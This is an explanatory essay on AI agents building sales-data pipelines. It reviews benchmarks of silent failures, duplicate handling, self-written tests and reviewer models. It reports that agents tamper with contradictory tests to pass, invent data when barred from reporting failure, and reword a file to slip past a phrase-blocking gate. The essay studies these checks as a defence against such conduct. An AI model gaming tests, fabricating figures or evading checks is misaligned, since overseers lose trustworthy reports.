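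When the auditors let Claude Opus 4.5 see the answer key, it found a query that reproduced the key for 630 of the 660 columns. It was a stronger model than the one that had failed, so the comparison isn't exact, but writing the SQL was clearly possible in nearly every case. The first agent had no way to tell which of several plausible queries gave the intended result, and the manager's agent would have the same problem.

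Benchmark creators remove most of the ambiguity before an agent sees the task. Jin and colleagues described every column partly for this reason. Ma and colleagues reworded their questions until reviewers agreed on a single answer, and left out open-ended ones such as why sales are falling. Meng and colleagues had only the engineers' code, so they used a language model to reconstruct the original requests from it. Experts then deliberately added errors to the code, and the team revised the request and the test data until the faulty version gave a different result from the correct one. Fair grading requires this work, but it means the scores mostly measure how well agents build something that somebody has already defined.

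To fulfill the manager's request for "daily revenue by store", the agent must understand what she means and then build the table correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that it guesses her meaning correctly 70% of the time, and that when it does, it builds the table correctly 80% of the time. She would then get the right table 56% of the time. Better programming skills could raise the 80%, but raising the 70% by much would require better information about the shops or a question to the manager.

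The kRAIG agent takes the second route and asks for missing context before building. Its test covered only eight ELT-Bench tasks, which is too few to show how much the questions help. Even a perfect score on eight tasks would be consistent with a true success rate of about 70%. ELT-Bench also supplies most of the context that a real requester would leave out. A more useful test would delete the column descriptions, give the agent a request as short as the manager's, and let it question someone who knows the shops but can't read SQL.

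## Do the pipelines stay right when new data arrives?

ELT-Bench tests whether an agent can build a pipeline that works once, on a complete set of data. The shop manager's pipeline has to work every night while the tills keep sending sales records, some of which will arrive late, twice or in the wrong order.

### Why each sale doesn't arrive exactly once

The manager may not know that her tills can take card payments offline and upload them days later. According to Square's *Process offline payments*, the company planned to turn on the feature in April 2026 for every seller who hadn't opted out.

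Duplicates mostly come from retries. Suppose a till sends a $40 sale and gets no confirmation. Either the sale or the confirmation was lost, but the till can't detect which. Sending the sale again risks counting it twice, while giving up risks losing it. Kafka, a widely used system for passing records between programs, supports both choices. According to Confluent's *Kafka Message Delivery Guarantees*, "at most once" delivery can lose records after a failure, while "at least once" delivery never loses them but may repeat them. Kafka also has an "exactly once" option, but a firm that can't use it from end to end and must not lose sales has to expect duplicates.

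Online shops have the same problem. When something happens in a shop, such as a new order, Shopify can notify other software with a message called a webhook. Shopify warns developers that the same message may arrive more than once after a timeout or retry. According to Shopify's *About webhooks*, messages can also arrive out of order or not at all. Shopify therefore advises developers to refetch recent records periodically to fill any gaps, so the pipeline will regularly receive records it has already processed.

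A crash can create duplicates even if every sale arrives once. If the nightly job fails after adding two shops' sales, running it again may add them a second time. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI-Generated Data Pipelines*, a software vendor's blog post, Bergh (2026) points out that agents make this more likely because they tend to rerun failed commands.

The manager has no reason to mention any of this when she types "daily revenue by store", so the agent has to supply the requirement itself. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models do that when explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They drew up 60 plausible requirements and left different ones out of the prompts. The models reliably met an unstated requirement in 41.1% of cases, but in only 22.9% when it applied only under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller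 about bad weather. Counting a sale once if the till sends it twice is also a conditional requirement. The study tested older models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the percentages are out of date, but a prompt still gives a model fewer clues to a requirement about something that hasn't happened yet.

### What idempotency requires

Write *T* for the table and *f* for the code that adds a record *r* to it. Processing is idempotent if

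*f*(*f*(*T*, *r*), *r*) = *f*(*T*, *r*)

which means that a second copy of the record changes nothing. Suppose Tuesday's total is $500 when the $40 sale arrives. Code that simply adds each arriving sale produces $540, then $580 when the till sends the sale again. Code that first looks up the sale's ID, and skips any sale it has already counted, stays at $540.

Another method is to store the individual sales, then delete Tuesday's total each night and recompute it from them. MotherDuck recommends this kind of delete-and-insert step. It works only if the stored sales contain no duplicates. If the $40 sale is stored twice, the total will be $580 every time.

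A sales record that arrives twice can distort sums and counts, including revenue. It doesn't change the largest sale on Tuesday or whether a shop sold anything, so figures like these need no protection against duplicates.

Records that arrive out of order cause a different error. Suppose a customer orders two mugs for $60, then drops one, and the correction to $30 arrives before the original order. A pipeline that keeps whichever version arrived last will record $60. It should keep the version with the latest timestamp, as Shopify recommends.

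### ArrivalBench

*ArrivalBench*, published in October 2026, tests whether agents write pipelines that handle all this. Of the nine earlier data-agent benchmarks Kothari examined, seven require something that would run repeatedly, but all seven grade it by running it once. At least one newer benchmark, Snowflake's data-eng-bench, includes idempotency across re-runs among its hidden checks. The best agent solved 73.8% of its tasks at the first attempt, but Snowflake's report doesn't separate the re-run failures from the rest.

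ArrivalBench has 40 tasks. In each, the agent gets a log of events, such as sales, and must write a script that keeps a table up to date. The agent learns that the script will run once for each batch of arriving data, on a database that keeps its contents between runs. The prompt doesn't mention late or repeated records. The agent has up to three turns to pass a snapshot test, which loads the whole log as a single batch.

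After the agent has stopped, Kothari replays the same log to its finished script in several ways. The replays can deliver some records late, out of order or twice, crash the script halfway through and restart it, or reload a past period. A few tasks also add a new column to the source. One rule decides whether the pipeline passes:

final table after any delivery schedule = table recomputed from the complete log

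The right-hand side doesn't depend on how the records arrived, so any difference comes from how the pipeline handled their arrival. The rule also separates a wrong table from a crash, while other tests often count both simply as failures. To check that the test works, Kothari wrote 42 deliberately faulty pipelines. Each passed the snapshot test and failed the replays designed to expose its fault.

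Eleven models each wrote five pipelines per task. In this table, the silent failure rate is the share of pipelines that produced a wrong table in at least one replay, out of those that passed the snapshot test and didn't crash during the replays. The last two columns each give the model's lowest pass rate on any single replay of that type.

| Model | Passed snapshot test | Silent failures in replay | Late or out-of-order records, worst pass rate | Repeated records, worst pass rate |
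| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 7.0% | 100.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 84.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 35.2% | 98.7% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0% | 45.3% | 96.3% | 54.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 48.2% | 98.9% | 51.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 85.1% | 52.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 52.2% | 78.7% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.9% | 52.4% | 77.6% | 50.2% |
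| Gemma 4 26B | 99.5% | 54.7% | 96.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 99.2% | 73.7% | 48.0% | 37.0% |
| Codestral | 86.0% | 79.2% | 34.3% | 33.4% |

Depending on the model, 86–100% of pipelines passed the snapshot test, but these results are almost no help in deciding which model to trust. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 100%, yet Sonnet 5's pipelines failed silently about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's in the replays. Every model had more trouble with repeated records than with late or out-of-order ones. About a third of the two weakest models' pipelines went wrong even when new records arrived in order over several batches.

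Asking a model for another pipeline wouldn't help much. Kothari had all eleven models repeat every task, and no silent failure rate moved by more than 5.9 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol failed again on all five tasks where it had silent failures the first time. With only 40 tasks, though, the rates are imprecise. GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 14.5%. Its lead over Opus 5 could be due to chance, but the gap between those two models and Sonnet 5 is too large for that.

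Kothari chose the replays to cause trouble, so these rates don't measure how often the manager would see a wrong figure in the morning. A faulty pipeline gives correct results until it meets a problem it can't handle, but a pipeline that runs every night has many chances to meet one. If there is a 1% chance each day that a till sends a sale twice, the chance of at least one such day in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%.

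The rates may also differ elsewhere. Kothari wrote or supervised all 40 tasks, 30 of them from drafts produced by a language model or templates, and nobody independent reviewed them. The logs are synthetic, and everything runs on one database engine, DuckDB, whose version of SQL may make some mistakes more likely than others. The prompt also told the agents that the snapshot test would be used to check their work, which may have encouraged them to aim only for that test. An agent with more than three turns and its own copy of the database could have tried a replay itself.

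Replaying one model's 200 pipelines took only 230 seconds on a single processor core and needed no language model. The simplest replay runs a pipeline twice on the same data and compares the two tables, so it doesn't need a known correct answer. It would catch a pipeline that counts a sale again on the second run, but it would miss one that wrongly includes test orders, because both runs would include them.

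### How $425 became $675

One of the failures came from a pipeline that did check for duplicates. Kothari's example has three sales worth $425 in total, one of them for $250. When a batch arrives, the pipeline checks each sale's ID against the table of past sales and adds the sale if its ID isn't there.

| How the sales arrive | Sales counted | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three in one batch | 3 | $425 |
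| The $250 sale again in a later batch | 3 | $425 |
| The $250 sale twice in the same batch | 4 | $675 |

In the second case, the first copy is already in the table of past sales, so the pipeline skips the repeat. In the third case, the database compares the whole batch with past sales before it adds anything. Neither copy of the $250 sale is in the table yet, so both pass the check and are added. Revenue is 59% too high and no error appears. The pipeline would also have to remove duplicates within the batch to fix this.

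A reviewer could easily miss this because the code does check for duplicates, and the check works when both copies are in the same batch, which is the case most people would think of first. For the shops, that could happen if a till sent a sale at 9:00, got no confirmation, and sent it again a minute later, since the nightly job would pick up both copies.

The mistake came partly from Kothari's instructions. In one experiment, the prompt recommended storing each sale only if its ID was not already present, then computing the table from the stored sales. This advice cut the silent failure rate from 52.2% to zero for Haiku 4.5 and from 16.7% to zero for Opus 5. Sonnet 5's rate was 54.4% with the advice and 48.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. All of Sonnet 5's failures involved duplicates. Kothari had believed the instructions were complete, but they didn't cover two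 copies of a sale arriving together, and Sonnet 5 had followed them literally.

Of the 200 pipelines it wrote with this prompt, 67 also had some protection against duplicates within a batch. When given duplicates, 40.3% of those 67 crashed and none failed silently. None of the other 133 crashed, but 72.2% of them gave a wrong table.

### One paragraph of warning

In another experiment, Kothari tested four models on the tasks with a short warning added to the prompt. The warning said that records might arrive late, twice or out of order, that the script might crash and restart, and that someone might reload past data. It also said that the final table had to match a recomputation from the complete log.

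| Model | Silent failures, before → after | Crashes, before → after | Any failure, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 7.0% → 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% → 0.0% | 5.0% → 1.5% | 21.0% → 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.2% → 10.5% | 9.0% → 37.0% | 51.0% → 44.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.2% → 35.1% | 30.5% → 29.5% | 67.5% → 54.5% |

(The first two columns don't add up to the third because the silent failure rate leaves out pipelines that crashed. The crashes also include a few cases in which a model refused the task or produced no pipeline.)

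For the two strongest models, one paragraph removed every silent failure. Their true failure rate could still be as high as 7.5%, the upper bound Kothari gives, because a model with that rate would complete 40 tasks like these without a failure about 4% of the time. Even so, this is a large improvement for very little work, and it suggests that these models could already write the safer code but had to be given a reason to do it.

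After the warning, Sonnet 5's silent failures fell by more than three-quarters, but its crashes quadrupled, so the share of pipelines with some failure fell only from 51.0% to 44.0%. It now often set the database to reject any row whose ID was already in the table. A repeated sale then stopped the whole job, when the pipeline should have skipped that sale.

If the pipeline crashes on Wednesday, the manager at least has no wrong total to rely on. But she can't repair it, and the same repeated sale may stop it again on Thursday. If she asks the agent to get the job running, the quickest fix is to remove the rule that rejects repeated IDs, which would bring back the silent failure. A specialist would be more likely to change the code so that it skips the repeat.

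### Who knows to write the warning

The manager would have to know that tills resend sales before she could warn the agent about it. But someone else could write the warning for her, and would need to do so only once. Kothari notes that it could go in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every request, or in a firm's coding standards. MotherDuck similarly suggests packaging good practice as a "skill" that an agent can reuse. The company that sells the agent could include such a warning for all its customers.

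This supports letting requesters ask the agent directly, because some of a specialist's knowledge can reach the shops without a specialist there. But the warning probably worked better in Kothari's test than it usually would, because it named the same kinds of trouble that the replays then tested and gave the model the exact rule for passing. A general warning written before anyone knows what will go wrong may leave something out, as Kothari's two-stage design did.

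Adding every possible warning can make a model follow each one less reliably. In tests by Yang and colleagues, accuracy fell by up to 19% as the number of instructions grew. But they also found that after a model update, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. If a firm's agent rewrites a pipeline with a newer model, the firm could therefore lose a protection that the old model added without being asked, so the most important protections are worth writing down even if the current model gets them right.

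The manager also has to decide whether late sales should change earlier totals, which no general warning can settle. Kothari counts a pipeline as wrong if it ever ignores a late record, but some systems deliberately drop records that arrive after a cutoff. The manager might want Tuesday's revenue to change on Friday when a late payment comes in. But if she pays staff a bonus based on Wednesday morning's figures, she might prefer to keep those figures fixed and show the late payment separately. She can decide this without reading any code, provided the agent asks her. If she wants the totals corrected, the pipeline should recompute at least the previous four days each night because of Square's 72-hour limit.

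### Four engineers with the same prompt

Some pipelines written by human specialists also failed silently. Kothari gave five of the tasks to four practising data engineers, using the prompt that contained no warning, and received 19 pipelines. Thirteen passed the snapshot test. Of the seven that qualified for the main comparison, four (57.1%) failed silently. The models' silent failure rates on the same five tasks ranged from zero to 68.0%.

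The engineers made different mistakes from the models. They did about as well as a typical model on repeated records, but only three of their seven pipelines handled late records correctly, and only three handled out-of-order ones. All the models except Codestral did better on those. Kothari had expected the engineers to fail silently only 5–15% of the time.

This is too little evidence for a fair comparison of people and models. The engineers were Kothari's professional contacts, worked unpaid, and had no chance to correct a script after seeing it fail. In a firm, they would have colleagues and existing code to draw on. Still, the result counts against the idea that a pipeline is safe because a specialist wrote it. The engineers received the same incomplete request as the models, and most of them presumably knew what a duplicate was. A specialist who adds replay tests would protect the shops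 more than one who writes the code by hand and runs it once.

### When the pipeline forgets

A duplicate check that works today can fail after a long enough outage. A pipeline recognises a repeated sale by comparing its ID with those already stored, but many systems delete old IDs to save space. Sharma (2026) studied this problem in pipelines that charge customers' cards, in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*. A payment company might keep each charge's ID for 24 hours. If the pipeline crashes and repeats a charge after those 24 hours, the payment company treats it as new and the customer pays twice.

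Whether this can happen depends on how old a record can be when the pipeline processes it for the second time. Sharma calculates that age as

*H* = *c* + *p* + *d* + *r* + *δ*(*d* + *r*) + *Λ*

Here *c* is the time between the pipeline's saved checkpoints, *p* is the minimum pause between them, *d* is how long the pipeline stays down, and *r* is the delay before it restarts. *δ*(*d* + *r*) is the time needed to clear the records that pile up while it is down. Sharma normally sets *δ* to 1, so clearing the backlog takes as long as the outage did. *Λ* is how late the source may deliver a record.

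Suppose the shops' pipeline keeps sale IDs for 24 hours, crashes at six on Friday evening and restarts at nine on Saturday morning. After this 15-hour outage, *H* is about 30 hours even if the other delays are negligible. The pipeline could therefore have deleted a sale's ID by the time it receives that sale again. With these settings, any outage longer than about 12 hours carries this risk.

This mistake is hard to find by reading the code, because the numbers are in different places. The checkpoint interval might be in a configuration file, the expected outage in a document for the staff on call, and the payment company's time limit on its website. Each number looks reasonable on its own, and the mistake shows only when someone combines them. Ordinary tests can miss it too. In Sharma's experiments, simulating a five-minute outage revealed only 15% of these defects, and finding them all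 required simulating a 12-hour outage.

Sharma worked mostly with 630 artificial pipelines and wrote both the faults and the rules for detecting them, so the study can't show how common such faults are. Sharma did confirm the mechanism by killing a running pipeline connected to a real Kafka server in 16 selected cases, each of which produced the predicted result. A chain of four shops could avoid the problem by keeping every sale ID permanently, since it has too few sales for storage to matter. An agent that copies a much larger company's settings might not keep them.

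### Eight weeks of failures in a running system

Replay tests cover only the problems that someone has thought to include. To find out what else goes wrong, researchers have to watch a system run for a long time. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, did this with a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs, collected notes and sent its owner daily summaries. Like a sales pipeline, it had nightly jobs, stored data and reports for someone who doesn't watch the code run.

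Between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator showed no problem. The incidents fall into five classes.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The computer works differently from what the developers expected | 1, plus 6 smaller events | An unusual character stopped the monitoring script, and nobody noticed for seven days |
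| The design rests on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, but the file was in a fourth, so the program ran without its filter for five days |
| The system hides an error or removes the useful details | 5 | A daily summary failed two days running with a generic error message, while the real cause was a used-up quota |
| A language model turns an error into a believable story | 4 | A summary announced a software release that had never happened |
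| Someone misses a step, or a diagnostic tool can't see the problem | 8 | The developers finished and tested a new daily job, but nobody put it on the schedule |

Most of these could happen in any software. The fourth class is mostly specific to systems that use language models, although one of its incidents involved an ordinary fallback program that produced a convincing but empty review.

In the clearest example, a nightly job was sending about 290 notes to a language model in batches when a malformed character in one note cut a request short. The receiving program rejected the request with an error message. The job wrote its error messages to the same place as its results, so the next step saved them as findings. A model then searched the findings for common themes, picked out the repeated platform errors and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face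 is a company that hosts AI models). The system sent this to the owner as a normal daily insight. The most important part of the fix was a single change that sent error messages somewhere else.

Something similar could happen at the shops if the manager asked for a sentence of commentary with each day's revenue. If the connection to Square failed and returned no sales, the pipeline might report $0 for Adelaide and the model might attribute this to a quiet Tuesday, which would make the wrong figure easier to believe.

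Failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest case, a backup job had no permission to write to an external disk. Wu's investigation tools had no permission to read the disk either, and returned empty results that were mistaken for normal ones. Wu found that such long failures usually came from untested connections between simple parts, and rarely from complicated code.

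The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks, but its owner caught about 70% of the silent failures by noticing something odd in the output, such as a shallow summary or a missing one. Wu then set aside half an hour a week to read the output as an ordinary user would. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the system's regular audit at the time would not have fully prevented any of them. Checks added afterwards would stop 13 of them from happening again.

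The comparison somewhat understates how well the tests work, because a problem that a test caught at once would never have become a silent failure and entered the study. The study also covers only one system, which has an unusually attentive owner, and Claude helped build the system, investigate its failures and write the paper. But evidence from seven other agent systems shows that the problem isn't unique to Wu's. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs, about 17%, on security-focused tasks.

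Reading the output worked partly because Wu knew the system well enough to recognise an odd result. The shop manager has a similar advantage with her own sales. If Adelaide normally takes $425 and the table shows $675, she may well ask why. But if a $40 sale is counted twice on a $2,000 day, the total rises by only 2%, and she would have no reason to question it.

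## Can automatic checks replace an expert reviewer?

The shop manager won't always notice a wrong total, so people who want her to use the agent directly argue that it can check its own work before she sees the figure. It can run the code, test it, have a second model review it, and trace each number to its source. These checks would catch different faults in the daily revenue table.

| Check | Could catch | Could miss |
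| --- | --- | --- |
| The code runs | A renamed column that stops the query | Adelaide's early sales under the wrong date |
| It passes tests | Refunds added instead of subtracted, if a test includes a refund and the right total | Any misunderstanding that the test's author shares |
| A second model approves it | A missing filter that the instructions asked for, or a test that can't fail | A mistake in the instructions themselves |
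| Each number has a recorded source | A total the agent invented | A total from a faulty query |

### Code that runs and does the wrong job

*When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (Morabito and Wu, 2025) describes two programs that passed the first check but didn't work. The first was meant to run a trained image model on a small circuit board. It compiled without errors, but it only read a colour sensor and never used the model. The second loaded and analysed a dataset, printed a success message and reported the location of a new file that it had never saved, so the next step in the pipeline failed.

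Software can easily check that a file exists. Checking that a program does the right job takes a test, and someone has to decide what result the test should expect. (Morabito and Wu used GPT-4o and several smaller models of its time, so current models probably make these particular mistakes less often.)

### Why the agent's tests share its mistakes

An agent that mistakes Square's UTC timestamps for local time might test its code with a sale made early on Tuesday in Adelaide and expect the code to date it Monday. The test would pass even though the date is wrong, and the agent would probably repeat the mistake in any further tests it wrote.

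In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect with five models. They collected solutions to programming tasks that ran normally but gave wrong results, then had the models write tests for them. A test detected a fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one. Tests written after the faulty code, in the same conversation, detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone.

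Models that saw both the description and the code detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than models that saw the code alone. Asking them to reason step by step or question their own tests didn't solve the problem, and neither did writing more tests. Coverage, a common measure of thorough testing, didn't reveal the problem either, because both the 14% tests and the 25% tests ran at least 95% of the lines of code on average.

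The detection rates are lower than they would be for ordinary faults, because Konstantinou and colleagues picked the hardest fault to detect in each task. Most of their models were also small, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap between 14% and 25% is more informative. It suggests that a simple improvement would be for the agent to write its tests from the request, in a separate conversation that doesn't contain the code. This helped even when the researchers made the descriptions vaguer, though their vaguest descriptions were probably still more detailed than "daily revenue by store".

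Separate conversations still leave most of the faults undetected, partly because the model can misread the same request twice. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models explicit specifications and inputs already known to trigger the faults, but the resulting tests detected at most about 30% of them. Good inputs aren't enough if the model can't work out the correct output for them, and the study concludes that people still have to check the expected results. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) also finds that writing a correct specification still requires a person.

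A bad test can also make good code worse. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined a sample of invalid model-written tests and found that 28% checked for something the specification did not require. For the shops, an agent might write a test that requires revenue to be zero or more. If Adelaide refunds more than it sells one day, the correct figure is negative and the test fails. The agent could make the test pass by replacing negative totals with zero.

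Agents' own tests catch ordinary mistakes. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a codebase written entirely by Claude. In 15 of the 105 cases where Claude wrote code, it made an error and corrected it before saving the change permanently. Eight of the errors were in the tests, four were in the code, and in three cases Claude had forgotten to update a test. This count includes only the errors that Claude found. In Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's session with Claude Sonnet, the decoding tool that failed on every new input had scored 50% on the agent's own tests.

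Replay tests avoid the problem because nobody has to know the right answer. Tests that compare two ways of computing the same figure avoid it too. For example, the four shops' revenues should add up to the chain's, and processing a month all at once should give the same total as processing it day by day. These comparisons would expose a shop that the pipeline counts twice in one total and once in the other, but like replay tests, they would miss a mistake that affects both results equally.

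### When the reviewer is the same model

A second model can help if it notices things the first one doesn't. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* shows how checks can miss problems. It describes 170 silent failures, pieces of code that passed the available functional checks but were still insecure. In 48% of them, the agent had left out a protection the task needed. In 31% it had introduced a new weakness, and in the remaining 21% it had added a protection that didn't fully work.

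Four of the seven systems in the study divided the work among several agents. A reviewing agent had checked most of their failures but rarely flagged the security problem. Often the planning agent had left security out of the plan, the coding agent had followed the plan, and the reviewing agent had checked the code against the plan. The shops' agents could miss test orders in the same way. If the plan for the revenue table doesn't mention them, a reviewer that compares the code with the plan will find nothing wrong.

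All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini. On 26 tasks, at least three systems produced the same type of weakness, and these cases make up 107 of the 170 failures. The shared model could explain this, but so could the shared tasks and prompts, and the study can't separate these explanations. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and the researchers chose tasks to find varied failures, so the 17% failure rate shouldn't be applied to current agents. But the pattern is a reason not to treat agreement between copies of one model as independent confirmation.

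### A gate, a reviewer and 65 planted defects

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system with a more independent reviewer. The system analyses data from a space telescope that measures X-ray polarisation, and it writes the analysis tools it lacks. A lead agent writes a brief for each new tool, and a coding agent writes the tool and its tests.

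The tool then has to pass a gate of seven automatic checks:

1. Running the tests twice gives the same outcome, and tools that compute scientific results include a test for repeatable output.
2. The tests pass.
3. The text contains none of 35 phrases that often accompany invented results, such as "fake data" and "for now".
4. The code has no placeholder functions, and the change adds no binary data. (The gate passes random-number generators and fixed lists of values to the reviewer as warnings.)
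5. The code is valid Python.
6. The tool has a description and a test file, and changes only the folders it may change.
7. The numbers and files that the tool produces appear in the system's records.

The agents can't edit the gate, because the operating system blocks their access to the folder that contains it. This matters because agents sometimes tamper with tests. Zhou cites an experiment by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, who gave models tests that contradicted the task, so that a correct solution would fail. The strongest model still passed in 54% of the tasks, for example by changing the tests.

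A tool that passes the gate goes to a reviewing model, which reads the brief, the code and the gate's report. Zhou normally uses reviewing and coding models from different companies, since models tend to favour their own output and models from one family may miss the same errors. Each review starts without information from earlier ones, because being told about an earlier approval can make a reviewing model more lenient. If the reviewer rejects the tool, the coding agent can revise and resubmit it, with a default limit of five submissions. Agents can use a tool once both the gate and the reviewer have approved it, but a person decides whether to add it to the trusted collection.

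To test these checks, Zhou planted 65 defects, each in a separate copy of the toolset, and submitted each copy as if the coding agent had produced it. The reviewer was GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Type of defect | Planted | Stopped by the gate | Stopped by the reviewer | Got through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented values, with a banned phrase nearby | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Invented values, with no banned phrase | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
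| Wrong results that a test exposes | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong results that the tests miss | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden limits, such as a plausible fixed constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing test file or description | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Defects designed to get past the gate | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |

The gate stopped all four wrong results that came with a test exposing the error, but none of the 15 that came without one. Its phrase list is also easy to get around. In one of the system's real analyses, the lead agent told the others that tests must never generate data, then asked for a test that did. The gate rejected the test file because it contained the word "synthetic". The coding agent reworded the text, and the reviewer approved the file with the hand-picked values still in it.

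The reviewer stopped 46 of the 47 defects that had passed the gate. A language model read the reasons for those 46 rejections and judged that 44 identified the planted defect. When Zhou switched off individual gate checks, the reviewer caught every defect those checks had stopped. It also rejected the one defect it had previously let through, so its verdict on an unchanged tool can vary.

This is a strong result, but the evaluation somewhat favoured the reviewer. Eleven of the 15 wrong results that the tests missed were copies of errors that reviewing models had already caught in Zhou's own analyses. Excluding those 11, the reviewer stopped 35 of the remaining 36 defects. With only 47 defects in total, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. Planted defects also show only how well a check handles problems that somebody has thought of.

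The reviewer also works from the lead agent's brief, as the coding agent does, so an error in the brief can mislead both. If a brief for the shops defined revenue as the sum of the "amount" column, a good reviewer might question that definition, but its main job is to check that the code follows the brief.

### What the false rejections mean

Zhou also submitted 69 changes with no planted defect. All of them passed the gate, and the reviewer rejected 40. Suppose that 100 new tools have passed the gate and 10 of them are faulty. At the rates in Zhou's test, the reviewer would reject:

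- 10 × 46/47, or about 10, of the faulty tools
- 90 × 40/69, or about 52, of the sound ones

That makes about 62 rejections, of which about 10 are correct. If agents improved until only one tool in 100 was faulty, there would still be about 58 rejections, and only one would be correct.

The 38 or so accepted tools would contain 0.2 faulty ones on average, or about one in 180, compared with one in 10 before the review. A firm could therefore use the accepted tools and have a specialist check only the rejected ones. It would still need the specialist, but she would review about 62 tools instead of 100.

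Calling all the rejected tools "sound" is generous, because Zhou says most of the objections were about real weaknesses, usually tests that didn't check enough. Many of those 52 rejections could therefore lead to a better tool. Others were partly due to chance. When Zhou submitted the same defect-free tool repeatedly, the reviewer sometimes accepted it and sometimes rejected it.

The coding agent can resolve many objections without human help. Of 25 attempts to build the same tool, using four coding models, 21 ended with an accepted tool. The other four failed with an objection from the reviewer unresolved. The median cost of an attempt ranged from $6.50 to $82, depending on the coding model. But resubmitting gives a faulty tool more chances to pass. If the defect stayed unchanged and each verdict were independent, a 1-in-47 chance of acceptance per submission would grow to about 10% over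 five submissions. In practice the agent revises the tool each time, which may remove the defect.

A more lenient reviewer would reject fewer sound tools. Zhou tried eight models from five companies as reviewers. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between none and 40 of the 69 sound changes. The lowest figures may belong to different models, but a reviewer with both would reject only about seven of the 100 tools, all of them faulty, and let three or four faulty ones through. That might be acceptable for a tool that someone uses only once. For a till connector that feeds every revenue figure, the shops should prefer the strict reviewer, but the manager couldn't tell a serious objection from a fussy one.

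Zhou's results give only weak evidence about whether the reviewer should come from a different company than the coding model. In five of the 25 attempts, both models came from OpenAI. The reviewer rejected an average of 2.8 submissions per attempt in those five, compared with 1.6 to 2.8 for the other coding models. These counts give no sign that the reviewer favoured its own family, but they can't reveal errors that both models miss.

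### Where a number came from

Agents sometimes invent data when they can't get it. Zhou cites an experiment by Yang, Liu and Xu, who gave seven models tasks with empty or insufficient data and forbade them to report failure. The models made up data in 57.1% of runs and didn't disclose it in 20.6%. When they were allowed to report failure, they made up data without disclosing it in 3.2% of runs. So an agent should always be able to report that it couldn't finish the job.

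Zhou's system also checks the numbers. Most of its agents can finish a task only by submitting a report, which a program called a validator checks. The validator accepts a number only if it appears in the recorded output of an approved tool or in the user's request, or if the report gives its location in a cited paper. It doesn't accept numbers from improvised commands, failed runs or artificial data.

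In one run, an agent improvised a command to calculate two values that no approved tool could produce. The final report listed both as "not measured". For the shops, a similar validator would stop an agent that couldn't reach Square from filling in typical Tuesday figures for Adelaide. The manager would see a gap, which is much safer than a believable but invented number.

But Zhou points out that provenance establishes only where a number came from. If a faulty tool passes the gate and the review, the validator will accept its numbers. The validator also checks only that a number appears somewhere in the cited output, so an agent could copy Adelaide's gross sales into the revenue column and the number would still have a valid source.

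One of Zhou's analyses shows how a traceable result can still be inaccurate. The system repeated a published study of X-rays from Cygnus X-1, which contains a black hole. All 14 of its measurements agreed with the published ones within the chosen margin of error, so a test that checked each number only against that margin would have passed them all. However, all ten measurements of polarisation strength were too low. The system reported this pattern but didn't find the cause. Researchers working on a related system traced it to the way the analysis weighted the data.

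The validator doesn't check the reasoning around the numbers either. In another analysis, an agent cited a paper in support of its interpretation, but the paper doesn't discuss the point. If the manager's report says that Adelaide's sales fell because of bad weather, provenance can confirm the sales figure but not the explanation.

### Comparing the computation with the request

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, propose a stricter check. They call the record of how an agent computed an answer its trace. A trace has integrity if it meets seven conditions:

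- it states the choices behind the computation, such as filters and groupings
- software can run it
- the tables and columns it names exist
- its operations match what the user asked for
- running it again on the same data gives the same result
- the final answer follows from that result
- a reviewer can inspect it

The fourth condition requires more than provenance. Suppose the manager asks for revenue without test orders, and the agent's query includes them. If nobody placed a test order on Tuesday, the query gives the right total for that day. The total has a recorded source and matches one worked out by hand, but the query will give a wrong total the next time staff test the checkout. A check that compares the query with the request would find the missing filter that same day.

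To make this comparison possible, Dutta and Moharir have the agent write an execution contract, a structured statement of the tables, filters, groupings and formulas it intends to use. For the shops, the contract might list "exclude test orders" and "group by shop number". Software can then check whether the query does both.

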